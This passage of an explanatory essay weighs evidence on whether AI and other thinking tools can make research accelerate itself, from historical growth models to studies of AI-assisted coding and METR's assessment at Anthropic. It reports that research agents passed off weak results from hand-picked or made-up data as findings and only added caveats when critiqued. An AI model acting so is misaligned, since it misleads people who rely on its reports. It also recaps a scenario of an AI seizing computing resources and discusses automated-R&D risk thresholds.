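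Kremer considered a version in which technology grows faster simply because there is already more of it, regardless of population. He rejected it as inconsistent with modern data, since productivity growth did not keep rising after the Second World War although technology kept improving. This counts directly against a strong, general loop in which knowledge speeds up its own growth, but his results don't rule out a weaker one. He showed that even if existing technology gave inventors no help (φ = 0), the growth rate would still rise with population, roughly quadrupling for every eightfold increase. The historical acceleration is therefore compatible with a wide range of values for the returns to knowledge.

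Hanson objected that smoothly accelerating curves fit the past less well than his sequence of jumps. The best such curve missed the data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004, while his own missed by 1.7%. But his model has more numbers to adjust, which makes a close fit easier. Both models also fit recent decades poorly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend. Kremer attributed the slowdown in population growth to richer people tending to have fewer children. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so this one may be temporary.

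### Counting milestones

Other writers tried to measure the pace of change directly, by listing important events and looking at the time between them. In 2002 the forecaster Theodore Modis combined more than a dozen such lists into 28 milestones, from the early universe to the internet. He assumed that all milestones were equally important, and that importance was the size of a change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A milestone that came 10 years before the next was therefore a change ten times as large as one that came 100 years before the next. The S-curve he fitted to the results was steepest near the end of the twentieth century, so he expected later milestones to come further apart.

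Kurzweil used the same lists in *The Singularity Is Near* to argue the opposite. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking toward the present, which he read as continuing acceleration. Modis objected in a 2006 article, "The Singularity Myth", that the lists were weaker evidence than Kurzweil made them appear, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth.

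Modis was right about the curves, but his own forecast had the same weakness, because near the middle of an S-curve, small changes in the last few milestones can move the predicted peak by decades. Both men also relied on lists of milestones that would probably show acceleration even if there had been none.

Suppose people make one important invention a year for 1,000 years. A historian listing them remembers all ten from the last decade, one in ten from the 90 years before that, and one in a hundred from the 900 years before that. The list contains 10, 9 and 9 inventions from these periods, with average gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years. On Kurzweil's chart, these inventions would fall close to a straight line. A historian in 1500 with the same pattern of memory would have found that history was accelerating towards 1500.

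Historians have good reasons for such habits. More records survive from recent times, and readers care more about events that still affect them. People also divide the recent past more finely. An author may list the telephone, the mobile phone and the smartphone separately, but give a single entry to stone tools, which people improved for more than two million years.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, reached a very different result in 2005. He counted thousands of events in a history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. By this measure, innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had been falling ever since. American patents per resident peaked in 1915.

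Lists tend to favour recent events, so a decline is more surprising than a rise. But a reference book has limited space. By Kremer's figures, the world's population quadrupled between 1875 and 1990, so if the book had given every decade the same number of entries, innovation per person would have appeared to fall by three quarters, regardless of how much people invented. Authors may also leave out recent inventions until their importance is clear. And Huebner divided by the world's whole population, including hundreds of millions of people who had little chance to go to school, let alone work in a laboratory.

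John Smart, who studied accelerating change, replied that much innovation now happens inside machines, where neither historians nor users notice it. For example, a driver sees the same pedals as fifty years ago, while software adjusts the engine many times a second. This is a fair criticism of counting famous events, but if hidden innovation is speeding up progress, it should eventually produce measurable gains, such as higher crop yields, faster chips or longer lives.

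## What weakens the feedback

Economists have compared decades of improvement in crop yields, computer chips and lifespans with the research behind them, and found that it took a rapidly growing number of researchers to keep many of these gains steady. If better thinking tools were making researchers much more productive, a constant number of researchers should have produced faster and faster gains.

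### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied this pattern across industries, products and firms. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth in some measure of progress divided by the number of researchers behind it. If 100 researchers raise corn yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

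The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law. Chip makers kept doubling chip density about every two years, but they came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is firmer evidence than Huebner's counts of famous events, since transistor counts don't depend on what a historian remembers. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity everywhere they looked. A follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020), cited on the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

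These figures give a rough value for φ, the returns to knowledge. With the number of researchers, R, added to the growth equation, it becomes dX/dt = gRX^φ. The percentage growth rate of X is then gRX^(φ−1), which stays constant only if R rises in proportion to X^(1−φ). For chips, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s.
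2. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings.
3. Dividing 4.2 by 21 gives 1 − φ = 0.2, so φ is about 0.8.

At that value, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the one before. If the industry had never added researchers, chips would have kept improving, but the tenth doubling would have taken about seven years instead of two.

The feedback looks much weaker across the whole economy. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) shows that research spending by American firms has roughly tripled since the late 1970s, while sales per worker have grown at a fairly steady rate. If that rate was 2% a year for 40 years, sales per worker rose 2.2-fold, and the same calculation puts φ at about −0.4. A negative φ would mean that existing knowledge makes new knowledge harder to find. But this estimate treats sales per worker as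 a measure of knowledge, which is a strong assumption.

The OECD describes a dispute over whether Bloom and colleagues chose the right measure of research productivity. Suppose 100 researchers add two bushels an acre to corn yields every year. That is a 2% gain when the yield is 100 bushels and a 1% gain when it is 200, so their measured productivity halves. It seems odd to say that their ideas have become harder to find when they add as many bushels as ever, but percentages are the right measure for the feedback argument because even exponential growth requires a constant percentage gain. Adding the same two bushels every year corresponds to φ = 0.

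A more serious objection, from Fort and colleagues, is that Bloom and colleagues measured growth and assumed that ideas had grown equally fast, instead of counting ideas. Fort and colleagues matched patents to nearly all American private firms with employees and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more at the end. Earlier studies that found a decline had often looked only at manufacturers or publicly traded firms, which account for a shrinking share of patents.

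A study by Fort and colleagues weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Many ideas are never patented, and those may be the ones that have become scarcer. Returns are also far from proportional, since a firm that spends twice as much gets only 39% more patents. The study found that a firm's own patents predict its growth as well as they used to, while the rest of its growth, which those patents don't explain, has weakened. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. If so, the feedback loop is weaker for a different reason, because it depends on one inventor's tools helping many others.

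Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute part of the decline in research productivity to changes in who becomes a researcher. If the most able people go into research first, each expansion brings in people who are slightly less suited to it, and average productivity falls even if ideas are as easy to find as before. Price had made a similar point about outstanding scientists.

### The burden of knowledge

Ideas could also get harder to find because people have more to learn before they can look. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing, however much their society knows, so they must learn earlier discoveries before they can build on them. As knowledge accumulates, inventors can either study for longer or learn a narrower subject and work with others who know the rest.

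Such a team invented the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was possibly the only person in the world at the time who could.

Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technical categories. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, although he could find birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample.

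Jones also compared fields by how much earlier work lay behind a typical patent, tracing the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Fields with more earlier work had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but their inventors did not start inventing any later. Jones argues that few people would enter a field that required ten extra years of study for the same income, so people choose a narrower speciality instead.

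These effects are modest. Starting a 35-year career 0.66 years later shortens it by about 2%. If a patent takes a team of 2.33 people as long as it used to take a team of 1.73, output per inventor falls by about a quarter. Neither comes close to explaining an 18-fold rise in the number of chip researchers. Narrow training may also do harm that patents don't record, such as a chemist missing an idea that any physicist would have seen.

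Thinking tools are also best suited to easing this part of the problem, the burden of learning what is already known. A good textbook or search engine reduces the time it takes to learn a subject. Once a computer program has learned a subject, its owner can copy it in minutes, and the copies don't have to learn it again, whereas every human chemist has to learn chemistry from the beginning.

### When output pays for more research

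Falling research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration, because a society can employ more researchers. If research effort grows in proportion to knowledge, so that R = rX with r constant, the equation becomes

dX/dt = g(rX)X^φ = grX^(1+φ)

Growth is then super-exponential whenever φ is above 0, even if it is well below 1. With the chip estimate of 0.8, the exponent rises to 1.8. With the whole-economy estimate of −0.4, it rises only to 0.6, and growth still slows unless research effort grows faster than knowledge. So whether the reply works depends on which measure of progress is more accurate.

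In Kremer's model, population growth linked rising wealth to faster invention until richer people began to have fewer children. Machines that did research could restore this link, because a richer economy can afford to build more of them.

New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* describes an imaginary society in which each technological step takes twice as much research as the last. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, each step takes a century. Then machines take over all the research, and each step lets the society build more of them.

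| Growth in the number of machines at each step | Years taken by the first four steps |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 100, 20, 4, 0.8 |
| 4 times | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 |
| 2 times | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 1.5 times | 100, 133, 178, 237 |

Progress speeds up when the number of machines grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In the bottom row, the society keeps building machines, but its progress still slows down. The figures are invented, and all four rows depend on machines doing every part of the research.

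### Steps the tools don't speed up

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly tend to become a smaller part of the economy. Farmers grow far more food with far fewer people, and food now takes a small share of spending. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share and increasingly determine how fast the whole economy can grow. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* contrasts cheap televisions with expensive healthcare and education, and cites Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson's finding, from American data, that such uneven progress has slowed overall growth.

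Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to automation, including the automation of research. In their model, production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the weakest tasks limit output. They concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

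Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them for reading and analysis and half for laboratory work. If a tool does the reading and analysis instantly, the project still takes 50 days, so it goes exactly twice as fast. In general, if a tool makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast.

| Share of the work the tool speeds up | Tool 10 times as fast | Tool 100 times as fast | Tool infinitely fast |
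|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

In the top row, increasing the tool's speed from 10 to 100 times the original hardly helps. The 15% of Licklider's thinking time that a computer could not take over likewise limited how much a faster computer could help him.

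The limit of two applies if the analysts leave the project once the tool replaces them. If they instead retrain and join the laboratory, and the doubled staff can finish the laboratory work in 25 days, the project goes four times as fast. Aghion and colleagues include this effect in their model, where automation lets the same workforce concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more people.

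Automation can continue for a very long time without making growth accelerate. New Things Under the Sun gives an example in which machines take over 2.3% of the remaining research tasks each year, leaving people with about a tenth of the original tasks after a century. The number of human researchers grows by 0.7% a year, so the number working on each remaining task grows by about 3% a year and doubles every 23 years. If each step takes twice as much work as the last, society makes one step every 23 years, instead of one a century without automation. This pace is the same whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%, because it depends on how fast people hand over tasks, not on how many they have already handed over.

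The history of computing fits the bottleneck explanation fairly well. Researchers handed typesetting, statistical calculation and searching old journals over to computers, yet overall growth stayed steady or slowed. A weak feedback loop would also explain that history, so we can't conclude from it that bottlenecks were the cause.

The result changes completely when machines can do every essential task, because no human task is left to hold up the rest. Growth can then accelerate, as in the top rows of the earlier table. The result can also change if people find ways around the tasks machines can't do. For example, if only people can run experiments, ten times as much computer analysis might let them learn as much from half as many experiments. New Things Under the Sun says the most critical assumption in the example is probably that every task is essential, and judges that this holds for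 a large part of research.

Even where the brake holds, it may be weaker than it sounds. A tool that speeds up 99% of research without limit makes the whole process up to 100 times as fast, which would fit a century of progress into a year. People would hardly notice the change from one year to the next if this automation took a century, but if it took ten years, it would cause an enormous burst of growth, even though the growth would not keep speeding itself up forever.

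### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Extra people can help with many of the remaining tasks, but they can't make a mouse age faster. Kevin Kelly raised this problem in 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He expected an AI cleverer than people to appear, possibly well before 2045, and thought it would speed up science, but he expected very little to happen the day after it appeared.

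Kelly used "thinkism" for the idea that someone clever enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours and works out how artificial proteins fold a few hours later. It emails orders to laboratories, and within two days a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly thought people who believed this had confused intelligence with work.

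He argued that scientists don't yet have the data needed to cure ageing, and can't get it by reading everything already published. They have to run experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

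There are good answers to much of this. For example, suppose one of 64 drugs makes mice live longer, and each trial takes three years because mice live about that long.

- Researchers who test one drug at a time need about 32 trials on average, or almost a century.
- If they can safely mix drugs, they can give half of the remaining candidates together in each trial and find the right one in six trials, or 18 years.
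- With 64 laboratories they can test every drug at once and finish in three years.
- If a reliable simulation rules out 60 of the drugs beforehand, they need only four laboratories for those three years.

Better planning alone cuts the wait from a century to three years. Researchers could avoid the remaining three years if an early sign in the blood predicted how long a mouse would live, but they would first need long trials to show that it did. If each new drug builds on the results of the last, five generations take 15 years, however many laboratories join in.

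Protein folding provides evidence for both sides. AlphaFold, an AI system, now predicts the shapes of proteins that biologists used to work out slowly in the laboratory, so one step that Kelly found absurd was largely a matter of computation. But AlphaFold's speed depended on earlier laboratory work, because its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century.

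How much the waiting matters depends on the field. Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory and programmers can test many small changes in seconds, but drug companies have to wait for patients and physicists for the collider. If each round of improvement needs a physical trial, the round can't be shorter than the trial, and Ord's work on generation times suggests that growth then stays finite. Kelly's argument is therefore strong against overnight discoveries but much weaker against decades of progress in a few years. He told readers they could relax about a singularity in their lifetimes, but his examples don't support a claim that strong.

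### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If the feedback were overcoming these obstacles across the economy, the effect should eventually appear in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy faster and faster and growth rises sharply.

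Nordhaus had circulated a first version in 2015, and it already treated the key question as how easily information technology can replace other inputs such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1.25 and computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms buy about 14% more computing per worker, so computing takes a larger share of their spending. If it is 0.5, they buy only about 5% more and the share shrinks, as Baumol would have expected. In a simulation that Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, kept the number of workers constant and let technology make capital 10% more effective every year. Capital slowly took over the economy and growth accelerated, although the pace of innovation never changed.

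*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the 2021 article, lists six indicators to check. As a singularity approaches, productivity growth should speed up, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should move towards 100%. The other indicators are the price of capital, the ratio of capital to output, information technology's share of capital, and wage growth.

According to Hanson's account of the 2015 version, four of the six indicators were moving in the wrong direction. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. The capital share was rising, but far too slowly to suggest a dramatic change soon. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100 according to the forum post.

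It isn't clear that anyone has repeated all six tests since. Fort and colleagues assembled data through 2021 that are relevant to one of them, and these data show no speedup in sales per worker.

The tests are good evidence that computers had not set off runaway growth in the whole economy by the late 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about the 2040s, because an economy approaching a singularity can look ordinary for a long time, as in the earlier example with φ = 1.5. Nordhaus's indicators also cover whole countries, so they might not show an acceleration that began in a few AI laboratories.

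## How strong the feedback is in AI research

AI companies now use their systems to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next ones. Solomonoff's equations described machines that join the researchers in this way, but for now people still direct the work. The strength of the feedback depends on how much AI speeds up the people who use it, how much faster their AI then improves, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

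### Programmers with and without AI

Most of the evidence on users comes from programmers, whose work leaves detailed records and makes up a large part of AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has run two randomised trials. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the first, from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, so the developers couldn't save it for the tasks it suited best.

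The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they had expected AI to speed up their work by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had done so by 20%. This is a strong reason to doubt any figure based on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason.

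If developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, a trial can miss a large gain. Suppose a developer has 24 two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 12 of them but doesn't help with the others. AI would save 12 of the 48 hours, or 25%. If the developer submits only the 12 tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't tell by how much.

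*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for approval. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

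These developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure, well below the raw doubling. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

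Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This difference may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the developers worked on mature projects.

The extra code also needed review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality did not fall, but serious faults can take longer to appear.

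In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

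| Measure of output | Output with all these tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, as one would expect if people still have to review, combine and release what the AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who do that work. They also found more new apps in online stores, but no increase in total use of new apps.

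Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found a similar pattern in a study of more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more code, but their rate of completing planned tasks and features did not clearly change. The average wait before a set of changes became part of the product rose by 49%.

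These results are less discouraging for AI research than for software sales. A researcher may write a program to test one idea, read the result and throw the program away. The program is never released, but it can still help improve the next model.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish figures about their own use of AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected most of those in the table. The staff estimate for October comes from *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

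| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic | About 4 times | Staff estimates of their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 64% | How often Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do in AI research |
| OpenAI | 100 times | Growth over six months in the share of research computing spent on AI that writes code for the company |
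| Anthropic | About 12 times | Staff estimates of their productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 |

These figures are all self-reported, and none measures the share of research that AI does. OpenAI's figure is about spending, and a hundredfold rise could be from 0.01% of its research computing to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. Choosing well between options is closer to research than writing code is, but someone still has to find good options first.

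Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from the eightfold rise in code how much more research gets done. He argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. It is doubtful that each line is as useful, since developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as much code but released only 1.3 times as much software.

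Staff estimates share the problem that METR's first trial exposed. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and broad questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, because time saved can overstate the benefit. For example, a researcher might use AI to make a chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken two days. If the chart was barely worth an hour, the researcher would never have spent two days on it, so the gain is very small. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times the value, but says there are reasons to doubt the size of the increase.

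Time savings on individual tasks can be much larger than the gain in total output. METR (2026) examined records of seven of its own technical staff using an AI coding agent. They appeared to finish the tasks where they used it 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations and reports traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. The true share must be higher, because much AI-written code carries no label.

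### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A better test is whether a laboratory's models are improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence so far on the feedback inside a leading laboratory. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models.

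The main result, as quoted by The Indian Express, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not cause this.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so by this estimate AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

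Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower than METR's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5. A later report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times.

The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers. METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speedup is a return to normal.

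One-off advances can also look like feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies began releasing these models in late 2024, so they explain that acceleration better than the later speedup METR found. But a similar advance could have contributed to the later speedup, and METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

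Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

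Anthropic's staff thought they were 12 times as productive, while the company's models improved about twice as fast. Both figures could be roughly right if AI speeds up only about half of the work, because the unaided half limits the overall gain. Researchers may also be waiting for computing time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. But METR considers the staff estimates very weak evidence, so the simpler explanation is that people overestimated the gain again.

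METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

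### Agents with a research question of their own

At Anthropic, AI mainly assists human researchers. But Solomonoff's last stage, and the versions of the argument that predict the most explosive progress, require machines that can do research by themselves.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and web access, but it could not look up the answer because the paper had not yet been published. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

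Both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

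Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test several of them.

Agents have done much better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list a search for faster ways to train a small language model, and the company that ran it says its agents beat the human baseline. A laboratory can use many such gains even if its agents never have an original idea. In Engelbart's terms, the agents are good at improving a known process but still poor at deciding what to improve. If that continues, the supply of good questions will limit how strong the feedback can become.

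### When the acceleration would sustain itself

A faster pace doesn't show that the feedback can keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up even with no growth in the number of human researchers, the computing power for training or other outside inputs. Their model requires a product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

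return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Algorithms are measured by their efficiency, which is how little computing a laboratory needs to train a model of a given ability.

- The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. Efficiency and research effort each seem to have roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
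- A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. They infer this from how scores rise with training compute.
- Nobody has measured how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

For each gain in algorithmic efficiency to lead to another of the same size, a one-point rise in a model's score must increase research effort by about 15%. If AI researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, their next model scores 0.065 points higher. At 15% per point, this adds about 1% to research effort, which leads to another 1% gain in efficiency. Above 15%, each gain leads to a larger one.

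To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers little or no help at the start of this period, and used the Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold gain by the end. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point, less than the 15% that the model requires.

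The product works much like Yudkowsky's k. It is about 0.6 at 9% per point, so an initial gain of 1% eventually grows to about 2.4%. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast as before even if the acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the calculation is rough and think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over all 16 points wouldn't show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

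The threshold depends on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the threshold for several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, using the same formula and their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort each point must add |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
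| 10 times | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to make the feedback loop self-sustaining. But the 9% figure depends on the staff being right about their fourfold gain, and a gain of 4% per point is too small in every row. OpenAI's rapid increase in spending on coding AI also suggests that research effort may be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. The evidence suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it is too weak to rule out the possibility that it is.

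Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last, because some algorithms can only be improved so far. If the programs that run a model's calculations already use half of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double their efficiency. AI might reach such limits very quickly, while harder problems, such as finding a new kind of model, slow overall progress.

### Money, delays and other laboratories

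The estimate of 9% against 15% leaves out the money that better AI brings in. An April 2026 NBER working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek includes it. In their model, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, better AI raises output, which pays for more computing power and data, and these improve AI further. Davidson and his co-authors treat all these links as one network and ask whether the network as a whole amplifies a gain.

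In Cunningham and colleagues' version with constant returns, the strengths of the separate loops add up. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through money add 0.5, the total is 1.1, and progress could keep accelerating even though neither would be enough alone. Nobody has measured the strength of the loops through money. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but much of their spending still comes from investors who expect AI to earn the money later. These loops are also slower, because building a data centre takes longer than changing a program.

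Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related condition in a different way. His number R is the gain in research productivity from better AI, multiplied by the share of this gain that survives testing and training, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The threshold is 1, as it is for k.

In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing R. A laboratory can therefore advance fast while the feedback is weak, or cross the threshold long before anyone notices. Delays also limit growth. If R is 1.2 and each generation takes six months, an initial improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double, however fast the researchers work in between.

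Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units in its own next round and 0.4 in the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they get 1.1 units from each unit of improvement. Following Engelbart's advice to share methods of improvement would strengthen the feedback in this case. The example also gives some support to McCandlish's reason for keeping Anthropic's methods secret, since wider sharing could speed up the whole industry.

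### Gains outside AI research

Faster AI research speeds up invention in general only if the resulting AI is useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic value. The research loop needs only the narrow abilities.

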